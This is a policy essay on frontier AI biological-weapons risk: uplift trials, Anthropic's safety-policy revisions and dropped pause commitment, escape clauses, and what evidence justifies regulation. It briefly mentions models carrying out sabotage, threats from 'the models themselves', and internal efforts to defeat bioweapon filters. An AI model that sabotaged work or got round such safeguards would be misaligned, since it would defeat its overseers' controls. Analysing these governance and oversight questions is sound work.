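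Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported contrary evidence the same month in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

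The two studies are consistent if AI helps much more with knowledge than with practical work. But people who think knowledge is the main obstacle to a biological attack can still cite the fourfold improvement, while those who think the main obstacle is practical skill can cite the 5 percent.

Some experts had rejected that second view before the trial came out. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that companies' safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge and could create a false sense of security. One of their examples was a Norwegian extremist who had carried out complex chemical work for a bomb.

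### Evidence can narrow the disagreement

In reflections published by METR (2026), an organiser of the Active Site trial reported that the result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it. Several of them lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also settled a years-long argument about how well novices do without AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. This is the best evidence in this case for the designers' idea that shared tests can produce shared beliefs. However, seeing each other's forecasts probably caused some of the narrowing, and people who volunteer to forecast are unusually willing to change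 their minds.

The convergence also followed a result that made the danger look smaller, but the theory depended on evidence that would make sceptics more worried. The forecasters thought that even if a repeat trial found that AI multiplied success fivefold, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

### The models changed faster than the trials

While the Active Site participants were working, developers released four new frontier models. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic's strongest model was Claude Opus 4.6, which the trial had not included. A critic of the result could correctly object that the trial had tested obsolete models.

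Time was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, little for a frontier developer, but it took four people more than a year, and a company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. According to METR, the organiser proposed running large trials about twice a year, each covering several companies' models, and using them to check the quick tests run in between. This would work as long as companies could tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download.

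Scores on the quick tests kept improving. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached human level on all four sets of laboratory questions and scored 0.91 on the virology task where Claude Opus 4 had scored 0.72. Anthropic did not repeat the planning exercise with Opus 4.6. The company explained that it saves expensive human trials for weaker models, whose safeguards depend on the results; the strongest models get ASL-3 safeguards in any case.

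This is a rational way to spend a testing budget, but it undermines the theory. Once Anthropic had applied the safeguards as a precaution, it had much less reason to find out whether a model had crossed the threshold, even though the people it hoped to persuade still needed to know.

### Anthropic's verdict

On 24 February 2026, six days after the trial was published, Anthropic assessed what the policy had achieved. It considered the safeguards a success because they had proved feasible at a reasonable cost and would have taken longer without the policy's pressure. It wrote that the plan to use thresholds to create consensus about risks "did not play out in practice", although there was "some of this effect".

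Anthropic's explanation was the zone of ambiguity, in which tests can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that they knew too little to be dangerous, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, partly because newer models had made it out of date. The company concluded that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

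The Risk Report contains the same ambiguity but is more precise. In it, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold, though it had "high uncertainty" about this. It put the resulting contribution to catastrophic risk at "very low but not negligible" because it believed its safeguards worked. A lawmaker who read both statements would learn that the models might be dangerous without safeguards and that Anthropic had safeguards in place. The lawmaker would have reason for alarm about developers with comparable models and weaker safeguards, but Anthropic's tests of its own models could not identify those developers.

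Anthropic had an interest in blaming the immature science of testing rather than its own choices, and it published this verdict together with a rewritten policy that dropped its commitment to pause. But the record from 2025 supports the verdict's main point, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted their uncertainty long before either needed it as an excuse.

Anthropic could have avoided some of the ambiguity. In 2025 it had published numerical cutoffs for its planning exercise, but none for a laboratory trial. Before the Active Site trial, it could have announced that, for example, a success rate 15 percentage points higher with AI would count as crossing the threshold. Outsiders would then have known in advance how Anthropic would interpret the result, even if they disputed the figure. They could still have argued about the trial's small size and how quickly the models were changing.

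### What other companies and governments did

Companies responded more than governments. Anthropic says that some developers besides OpenAI also added classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own. OpenAI was still treating new models as High in biology in August 2026. The threshold thus helped spread a safeguard among several competitors without a law requiring it.

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, the White House published an AI Action Plan that included national security testing of AI models and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Anthropic welcomed both measures. They address the same danger, but nothing suggests that Claude Opus 4 prompted them, and DNA screening is the responsibility of suppliers of genetic material, not AI developers. California's SB 53 and the European code also cover biological weapons, but both were well under way before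 May 2025, and neither requires other developers to match ASL-3. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

In February it was uncertain whether Anthropic's models had reached the first threshold. By September 2026 Anthropic was assuming that several of them could give novices significant help with known weapons, as MCNAIR noted in a review of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. The debate is now about the next threshold, which is whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to run more human trials and develop new tests for this.

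That same month Anthropic published a report on people who had apparently tried to use its models for biological weapons. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Evidence of real attempts may well persuade people whom test scores did not. But it cannot show how much the models would have helped, and Anthropic's threshold describes novices rather than state-sponsored developers.

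## Does a company's uncertainty weaken the case for rules that bind everyone?

Anthropic thought its uncertainty about biological weapons justified taking precautions itself but was only a weak reason for anyone else to act. If this argument is sound, it also applies to other companies and dangers, since tests may be just as ambiguous at the next threshold.

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

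1. The company cannot show that its model is dangerous. It can only fail to rule the danger out.
2. Lawmakers and competitors need stronger evidence before they accept a rule for everyone than the company needs before it protects its own model.
3. The company's precaution shows only that the model met the company's own, weaker standard.
4. Therefore, the precaution gives lawmakers and competitors little reason to support a binding rule.

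Anthropic's test results support the first premise for biological weapons, at least up to February 2026, and its precautionary policy supports the third. But Anthropic never defended the idea that outsiders need stronger evidence. The conclusion also applies to every binding rule, although the premises are only about rules that depend on showing that a model is dangerous.

### An illustrative example

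The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Dangerous models pass a quick biology test 95 percent of the time, and harmless ones 60 percent of the time. A model passes by answering correctly, so a pass is the worrying result. The company adds safeguards if the chance of danger is above 5 percent, and the legislature enacts a rule if it is above 50 percent.

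In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. If 95 of the dangerous models and 540 of the harmless ones pass the test, a model that passes has a 95 in 635 chance of being dangerous, or about 15 percent. The other 5 dangerous models and 360 harmless ones fail, so failing lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 1.4 percent.

After a fail, the company can therefore do without the safeguards. A pass changes nobody's decision, because the company would have added safeguards at 10 percent anyway and the legislature is still far from 50 percent. To bring the legislature to even odds, further evidence would have to be 540/95, or nearly six, times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless, compared with only about 1.6 times for a pass on the quick test.

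Four more passes on equally good tests would be enough if the tests were independent. They rarely are, because a model trained on a great deal of biology tends to pass all of them for the same reason. A laboratory trial could provide better evidence. The table adds two possible trials, both of which wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models. The strong trial detects 80 percent of dangerous models and the weak one a third.

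| Evidence | Chance of danger | Company | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Adds safeguards | Does not act |
| Fails the quick test | 1.4% | No safeguards | Does not act |
| Passes the quick test | 15% | Adds safeguards | Does not act |
| Passes, and a strong trial finds danger | 74% | Adds safeguards | **Acts** |
| Passes, and a strong trial finds none | 3.6% | **No safeguards** | Does not act |
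| Passes, and a weak trial finds danger | 54% | Adds safeguards | **Acts** |
| Passes, and a weak trial finds none | 11% | Adds safeguards | Does not act |

A strong trial would end the disagreement whatever its result, but a weak trial that found nothing would leave the company's and the legislature's positions unchanged. This is roughly what happened after the Active Site trial. The zone of ambiguity therefore depends partly on which tests companies choose to run.

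The example also assumes that the legislature starts from the company's estimate. A sceptical legislator who initially puts the chance of danger at 1 percent would raise that estimate only to 1.6 percent after a pass. To reach even odds, the legislator would then need evidence more than sixty times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

### Why lawmakers might need more proof

The two thresholds in the example, 5 and 50 percent, can be justified by comparing costs. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. Safeguards that remove the danger are then worth $20 billion if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is harmless. If they cost $1 billion, they are worth buying when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 percent, but if they cost $10 billion, that chance has to be above 50 percent.

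So the right standard of proof depends on what a measure costs and how much good it does, and it is the same whether a company or a legislature is deciding. A legislature considering the $1 billion safeguard should also act at 5 percent.

A rule that binds every company may need less proof to justify it than one company's own precaution. If attackers can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, one company's safeguards protect the public much less. Suppose half of the attackers a company blocks switch to another model. Its safeguard, which costs $1 billion, is then worth only $10 billion if the model is dangerous, so the company should use it only if the chance of danger is above 10 percent. A rule that covers every comparable model would stop attackers from switching.

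Lawmakers have better reasons to be careful. A law compels people who disagree with it, and a mistaken law is harder to correct than a mistaken company policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) gives this as a reason why Anthropic, which he runs, supported only transparency laws at first. Legislation written before the risks were clear could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He adds that Anthropic saw this with its own framework, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort.

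Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, who want "evidence-based AI policy", similarly argued in a 2024 article that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Because this standard applies only to highly committal policy, it supports requiring strong proof before a ban on a model, but not before a duty to report accidents.

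Casper and colleagues think that even this demand is easy to abuse. They quote three warnings against acting without enough evidence and identify the sources only in a footnote: a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a critic of climate action in 1990, and members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. The resemblance is embarrassing but doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody had comparable evidence about AI and biological weapons in 2024.

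The comparison does show that a high standard of proof benefits companies that would rather not be regulated. Anthropic regretfully used its argument to explain why other companies and governments had not acted. But any company that wants to avoid regulation can use the same argument, and has a reason to keep its own evidence weak.

### Precaution without proof

Under the precautionary principle, long established in environmental policy, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental damage (*When Should We Protect AI?*, 2026). *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) lists three conditions for applying the principle: the harm is uncertain, it would be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing is riskier than taking proportionate preventive measures.

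A biological attack would be serious enough for the principle to apply, and the zone of ambiguity meets its condition of uncertainty. The remaining condition requires the same comparison of costs as before. The principle therefore refutes the demand for certainty, but a legislature cannot use it to decide whether 15 percent is enough to justify a particular rule.

Legislators have passed binding law as a precaution when evidence was thin. In 2021, Birch and colleagues proposed that decisions affecting an animal should take its sentience into account wherever there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient. According to *When Should We Protect AI?*, this idea informed Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Because that Act mainly set up a committee to report on whether ministers had considered animals' welfare when making policy, it is a poor precedent for requiring expensive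 safeguards, though a good one for imposing a light duty.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) identifies a further difficulty. Precaution needs a probability threshold, and people may be unable to tell which side of it a case is on. Suppose experts initially put the chance that the model in the example is dangerous anywhere from 2 to 30 percent. After a pass, their estimates would range from 3 to 40 percent. Those with the lowest estimates would not add even the $1 billion safeguard, and none of the experts would support the $10 billion rule.

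Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence because there are no past cases to calibrate against. That is a good reason to be wary of the 10 percent in the example. But a legislature that refuses to estimate still has to act or wait, and either choice assumes something about how likely the danger is.

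The absence of past disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth flight. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failure on each flight would complete nine flights in a row 39 percent of the time.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also reject the idea that only observed harms count as evidence. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They are right about the principle, but that prediction rests on well-tested physics. AI, as the report says, lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so predictions about how much a model would help a novice deserve much less confidence.

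The case for precaution is strongest when the possible loss is so large that even a small probability matters. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the human right to life gives states a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, and that if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act too late. If the disaster in the example cost $20 trillion instead of $200 billion, the $10 billion rule would be worth passing at a 0.5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. A sceptic who starts at 1 percent and hears of a single pass would be above that threshold. But a sceptic could doubt the size of the disaster as easily as its probability, and the same reasoning would justify many other expensive rules against unlikely dangers.

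### Rules that produce evidence

One remedy for a lack of evidence is a law that helps produce it. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

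Under that approach, the company's uncertainty becomes a reason to regulate. In the example, a strong trial would find danger about one time in six and justify the $10 billion rule. The rest of the time, it would spare the company a $1 billion safeguard it probably did not need. A trial costing a few million dollars would be well worth the money for both sides. A law could require the trial even when a company has already added the safeguards, or make several developers share its cost.

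Companies may also have a reason to avoid collecting evidence or writing it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible fault could help an opposing lawyer win a case. Without a duty to document risks, a careful company creates evidence against itself that a careless one avoids. Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures to correct this, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they found only one fully in place in the United States, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added measures including incident reports and whistleblower protection.

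One of their less familiar proposals would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had this rule. It would help where disclosure alone does not, because a company that tested less than its competitors could lose a case over it.

But a disclosure duty works only if the evidence is informative. If companies run only quick tests, outsiders would learn only that many models pass quick tests. A legislature that wants to resolve the ambiguity would have to specify the kind of evidence it needs, and neither SB 53 nor New York's act requires a laboratory trial.

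### Cheap duties

Many disclosure duties would be worth having even if they produced no new evidence about danger, because they cost little. Suppose a duty costs the industry $20 million and reduces the expected loss by only 1 percent, perhaps because employees notice a gap between their company's published safeguards and its actual ones. If the model is dangerous, the duty is worth $200 million, so it is justified when the chance of danger is above 10 percent. For a model that has passed the quick test, that chance is above 10 percent but far below the 50 percent needed to justify the $10 billion rule.

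The sceptic who puts the chance at 1.6 percent would still reject the rule. Weak evidence can justify a rule that imposes a small burden, but only if the rule does enough good to outweigh that burden. The sceptic would therefore need another reason to support it, such as wanting to find out whether the danger is real.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections from industry. The first is that their proposed measures are too burdensome. They reply that large developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. The second is that disclosure will lead to liability and stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers to go further, which is how a democracy should work, but that will mostly reassure companies that expect the evidence to clear them.

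### Rules that apply by size

The duties in SB 53 and the European code cover models or companies above a certain size, so a regulator can apply them without first showing that any model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal published in June, also uses size thresholds. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

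Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that size is an imperfect guide to danger, but they consider thresholds based on it necessary. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds by arguing that a mistake does little harm when the rule requires little of companies. For example, if a registration rule accidentally covers a harmless model, the company fills in some unnecessary forms.

Rules for a whole class of models have another advantage, because lawmakers don't need to know which model is dangerous. They may be more confident that the class contains a dangerous model than that any particular model is dangerous, but how much more, if at all, depends on whether the risks are independent. Suppose five developers each have a model with a 15 percent chance of being dangerous. If those chances are independent, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one model is dangerous. If all five are dangerous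 or none is, the chance stays at 15 percent. The chances are probably not independent, because the main uncertainty is whether book knowledge helps a novice in a laboratory, and the answer is likely to be much the same for all five models.

A size threshold also settles only whom the rule covers. A law that banned every model trained with more than 10^25 operations could be applied without testing what the models can do, but its supporters would still have to show that the ban's benefits outweighed its enormous drawbacks. The threshold also becomes less reliable over time. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case lawmakers might have to add a threshold based on capabilities, which would again require assessing what a model can do.

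### Companies as judges of their own models

Anthropic had a commercial stake in the answer, which makes its testimony hard to use as evidence. An AI company can gain by understating a danger and releasing its model sooner, or by exaggerating the danger. When Amodei called in June 2026 for government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

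Regulators depend on such companies for much of their technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on federal AI policy, describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of complex information. It also distinguishes issue advocates, who bring evidence for a policy they already favour, from honest brokers, who bring evidence that widens the range of options. Anthropic's admission of uncertainty was more candid than most advocacy, but the company also had a policy to defend.

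Outsiders should therefore discount a company's conclusions about its own models. Doing so is not by itself evidence that the models are more dangerous, and it weakens any support the company's precautions gave to a binding rule, so on this point the objection helps the argument it was meant to attack.

A company's uncertainty does more damage when critics use it to move the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI show that they keep risks below a regulator's limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls for developers to prove safety in advance instead of leaving others to find failures afterwards. If the law in the example required a developer to show that the chance of danger was below 5 percent before releasing a model without safeguards, a pass on the quick test would not meet the requirement,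 because the 15 percent chance that was too low to justify a new rule would be above that limit.

Miotti supports this reversal with the example of nuclear power, where American regulators set the acceptable increase in cancer rates near a reactor at 0.1 percent. But lawmakers must first adopt such a burden, and those who doubt the danger have little reason to do so. The nuclear comparison also assumes that someone can measure the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. If no accepted method exists, a company could do everything right and still be unable to prove that its model is safe, so the requirement would work as a ban.

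Deadlines can reverse the burden of proof again. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that a federal agency evaluate the most capable models before release, with developers free to proceed if the agency missed its deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objected that granting "automatic permission" after a missed deadline inverts the usual precautionary logic. She suggested a limited extension instead. Under OpenAI's proposal, the models that are hardest to evaluate could be the most likely to reach the public without a finding.

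### Independent evaluators

An evaluator without a stake in the result could supply more persuasive evidence. Suppose a strong trial finds that the model in the example is dangerous, but outsiders suspect that the company wants strict rules. They think it would announce such a result for 30 percent of harmless models, rather than the 5 percent they would expect from an evaluator they trust. The company's announcement then raises their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 15 percent to only 32 percent. The same result from a trusted evaluator raises it to 74 percent, and the legislature acts.

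An independent evaluator can remove doubts about honesty, but only a better test can settle what a result means. If the evaluator repeats the quick test, they will get another pass, and the chance will stay close to 15 percent.

Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's revised 2026 policy required outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances, so in the meantime the company would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic considered broader review impractical because no well-established organisations could do it. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to hire such organisations would help create them.

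Anthropic's proposed legislation goes further and would require developers to engage a qualified evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's overall assessment. Anthropic also suggests that government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one.

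Khan doubts that enough qualified evaluators exist, and notes that an auditor paid by the company it audits has an obvious conflict of interest. She argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could conduct the assessments itself, perhaps sooner than it could build a private auditing industry. A government evaluator could also use classified weapons knowledge that companies lack. But it would still need better methods, and she warns that companies could shape the results by helping to write the tests.

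### The rules that need a finding of danger

The table applies the argument to different kinds of rule.

| Rule | Does it depend on finding that a model is dangerous? | Effect of the company's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or pause for models found to be dangerous | Yes | **Weakens it**, because nobody can make the finding |
| Expensive safeguards for every large model | Not to apply it, but lawmakers need strong reasons to pass it | Weakens it, unless the possible loss is very large |
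| Inexpensive safeguards for every large model | No | Weakens it only slightly |
| Duty to prove safety before release | No; the developer must show that the risk is low | Makes release harder, but gives sceptics little reason to pass the law |
| Laboratory trials and independent tests | No | **Strengthens it**, if the tests can resolve the question |
| Publishing frameworks and reporting incidents | No | Leaves it untouched |

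The enforcement part of Anthropic's proposal combines several of these. Anthropic suggests that an agency could act against a developer that failed to publish a required report or denied its evaluator enough time or access. In neither case would the agency have to judge the model itself. The agency could also act if the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. Under one suggested limit, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If the company and the evaluator both concluded that they could not tell whether the risk was significant, the agency could enforce the reporting and evaluation requirements but could not stop the model. Much would depend on whether a 15 percent chance that a model is dangerous counts as "significant", a word Anthropic does not define.

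Anthropic supported such powers only four months after describing its external case as weak. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that "the risks are clearly here", mainly because of what the company had learned about cybersecurity from its Claude Mythos Preview model. He still expected biological risks to come later. These positions are consistent if evidence about cyberattacks also makes warnings about biology more credible. Suppose the cyber evidence leads a legislator in the example to raise their initial estimate of the chance of biological danger from 10 to 30 percent. The same ambiguous pass on the biology test would then leave the estimate at 40 percent instead of 15.

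The argument from uncertainty is weak in the case of the ASL-3 safeguards, which prompted it. Those safeguards had proved affordable, so a law requiring comparable ones from every developer with a comparable model would need much less proof than a pause would, and Anthropic could have supplied the cost figures from its own experience. The main exception is developers that let anyone download their models, since a user who runs a model privately can leave out the software that blocks dangerous requests. For them, the same law might amount to a ban on releasing the weights, so it would need a correspondingly strong case.

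## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, but Anthropic never declared one. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote the policy instead, and version 3.0 no longer included a commitment to pause.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, recall that Anthropic had until then described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but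 was likely enough to prepare for.

### What Anthropic will do alone

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| A model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
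| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Apply protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with **security against states** |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the risk and its monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the model will not do so |
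| Replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of all AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, outside review | A strong argument covering **states, the company's own staff and the models themselves** |

Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had. The change affects future safeguards, above all RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights from theft by states. Anthropic had promised to meet that standard at higher capability levels, and now only recommends it to the industry.

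In the industry column, Anthropic asks for arguments because it had come to think that lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It conceded that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge. A legislator looking for safeguards to copy will find a concrete list for ASL-3 but nothing comparable for higher levels.

The table also has no row for cyberattacks. Version 3.0 dropped the subject, which Anthropic had previously only kept under assessment. Four months later, Amodei gave cybersecurity as his main reason for saying the risks had arrived. So he asked for stronger laws based on evidence about a danger for which his company's policy had no threshold.

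### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic promised two kinds of publication to make up for the lost commitment. One is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally. In it, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models pose just as much. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The August 2026 report discusses unreleased models and includes Claude's review of one of Anthropic's risk assessments.

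The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company promises to report publicly on its progress. By 2 April, Anthropic had met the easy goal of launching "moonshot" security research projects and replaced it with more detailed ones. A harder goal was to build an internal method for defeating its own biological and chemical weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

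Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it changed the threshold for AI research and required itself to disclose when it removes material from a public report. It also narrowed staff access to the complete version, which previously went to everyone with regular clearance and now must go to at least 200 employees. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 was still the newest on 2 December.

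### Escape clauses at three companies

Anthropic had already widened its original escape clause in October 2024. Under the new wording, quoted by Williams and Freund, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. By 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had escape clauses.

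| Framework | What competitors must do | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Reach a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while urging regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards if this adds no meaningful risk, but must announce it and **stay safer than the competitor** |
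| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar measures | May not adopt the measures itself |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Be clearly behind, or all have strong safeguards | **Must delay** its most capable models until it has a strong case for safety, or matches the others |

OpenAI's clause has the most careful procedure, but its standard still depends on the least cautious developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own to a very modest level and still have stronger ones, provided it judged that the change added no meaningful risk.

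Anthropic's old policy kept its safeguards in place when it knew too little about its competitors, but under the 2026 clause it has no duty to delay in that case. If a competitor is two months behind and nobody outside can inspect its safeguards, Anthropic is not clearly ahead and cannot show that the competitor is careful, so neither condition for a delay is met. This is likely to be the normal situation, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met.

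### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to devise scaling policies in 2023, led the rewrite. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always mentioned an exception in case competitors were careless. In his view, the policy was meant to prepare for regulation, and voluntary pauses had never been a central aim. But he accepted that people could easily have understood it as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

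Critics replied that Anthropic employees had told them many times that the policy bound the company, and that some people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

The written record partly supports both sides. The 2024 exception was in a footnote, while the main text plainly described a commitment. Even in version 3.4, Anthropic describes its old policy as a promise to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is hard to reconcile with an exception that depended on what other developers did. The fairest reading is that Anthropic made a conditional promise and let people believe that it was firmer.

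If many of the worried supporters did not know about the second condition, their agreement with the company was partly a misunderstanding. This matters because the original theory was that a conditional promise could unite worried people and sceptics.

### Karnofsky's case against the old policy

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The ambiguous biology results may have strengthened his case, but they did not prompt it.

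His first reason was the effect on Anthropic's own judgement. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be strong enough, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

Two episodes show where such pressure could act. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. In this case, the company had little to gain from finding that the model was below the threshold, because it published a sabotage risk report anyway.

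The other episode is more troubling. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Anthropic argued that a few dishonest employees added little to the biological danger, which came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That is plausible, but Karnofsky later described protection against such employees as unrealistic in the time available, so the deadline may have influenced the standard. Campos and others had feared in 2023 that a company would bend its rules in this way.

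The second reason was feasibility. The next levels would have required Anthropic to protect its weights from the most capable states. Karnofsky thought this could require pausing for years, while the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. He also noticed that staff worked hard towards ASL-3 because it was difficult but possible, whereas the higher goals were so daunting that people had little idea what to do next. If he is right, tying a threshold to an impossible safeguard does not even speed up the company's work on that safeguard.

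Finally, Karnofsky thought that a pause by one company would fail as a warning. He expected that Anthropic would be unable to prove its models were dangerous, so outsiders would dismiss the warning as a false alarm, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argued that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that all of them pause, because a company that has fallen behind seems to just want the others to wait.

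He objected to a company promising in advance to pause alone, especially when it first suspects danger and has the least evidence to show anyone else. He didn't rule out ever pausing alone.

### A pause as a signal

Williams and Freund wrote that a pause would have been "a credible signal" that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted efforts to address the collective action problem. They did not expect a Risk Report to have the same effect if it admitted an unacceptable risk and then justified releasing the model.

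The disagreement is partly about which doubt a pause would address. Giving up revenue to pause would be strong evidence that a company believes its own warnings, which should impress a senator who suspects AI companies of exaggerating danger to attract attention. It would be much weaker evidence that the warnings are correct, so it would do little to persuade a senator who already thinks the company is sincere but mistaken. Williams and Freund also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and concluded that it was better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honor.

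Other critics objected that Karnofsky treated political will as fixed. Public support depends partly on what the leading companies say. If they tell people that a pause is impossible or foolish, they cannot then cite the lack of support for one as if they had no influence on it. Williams and Freund similarly argued that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

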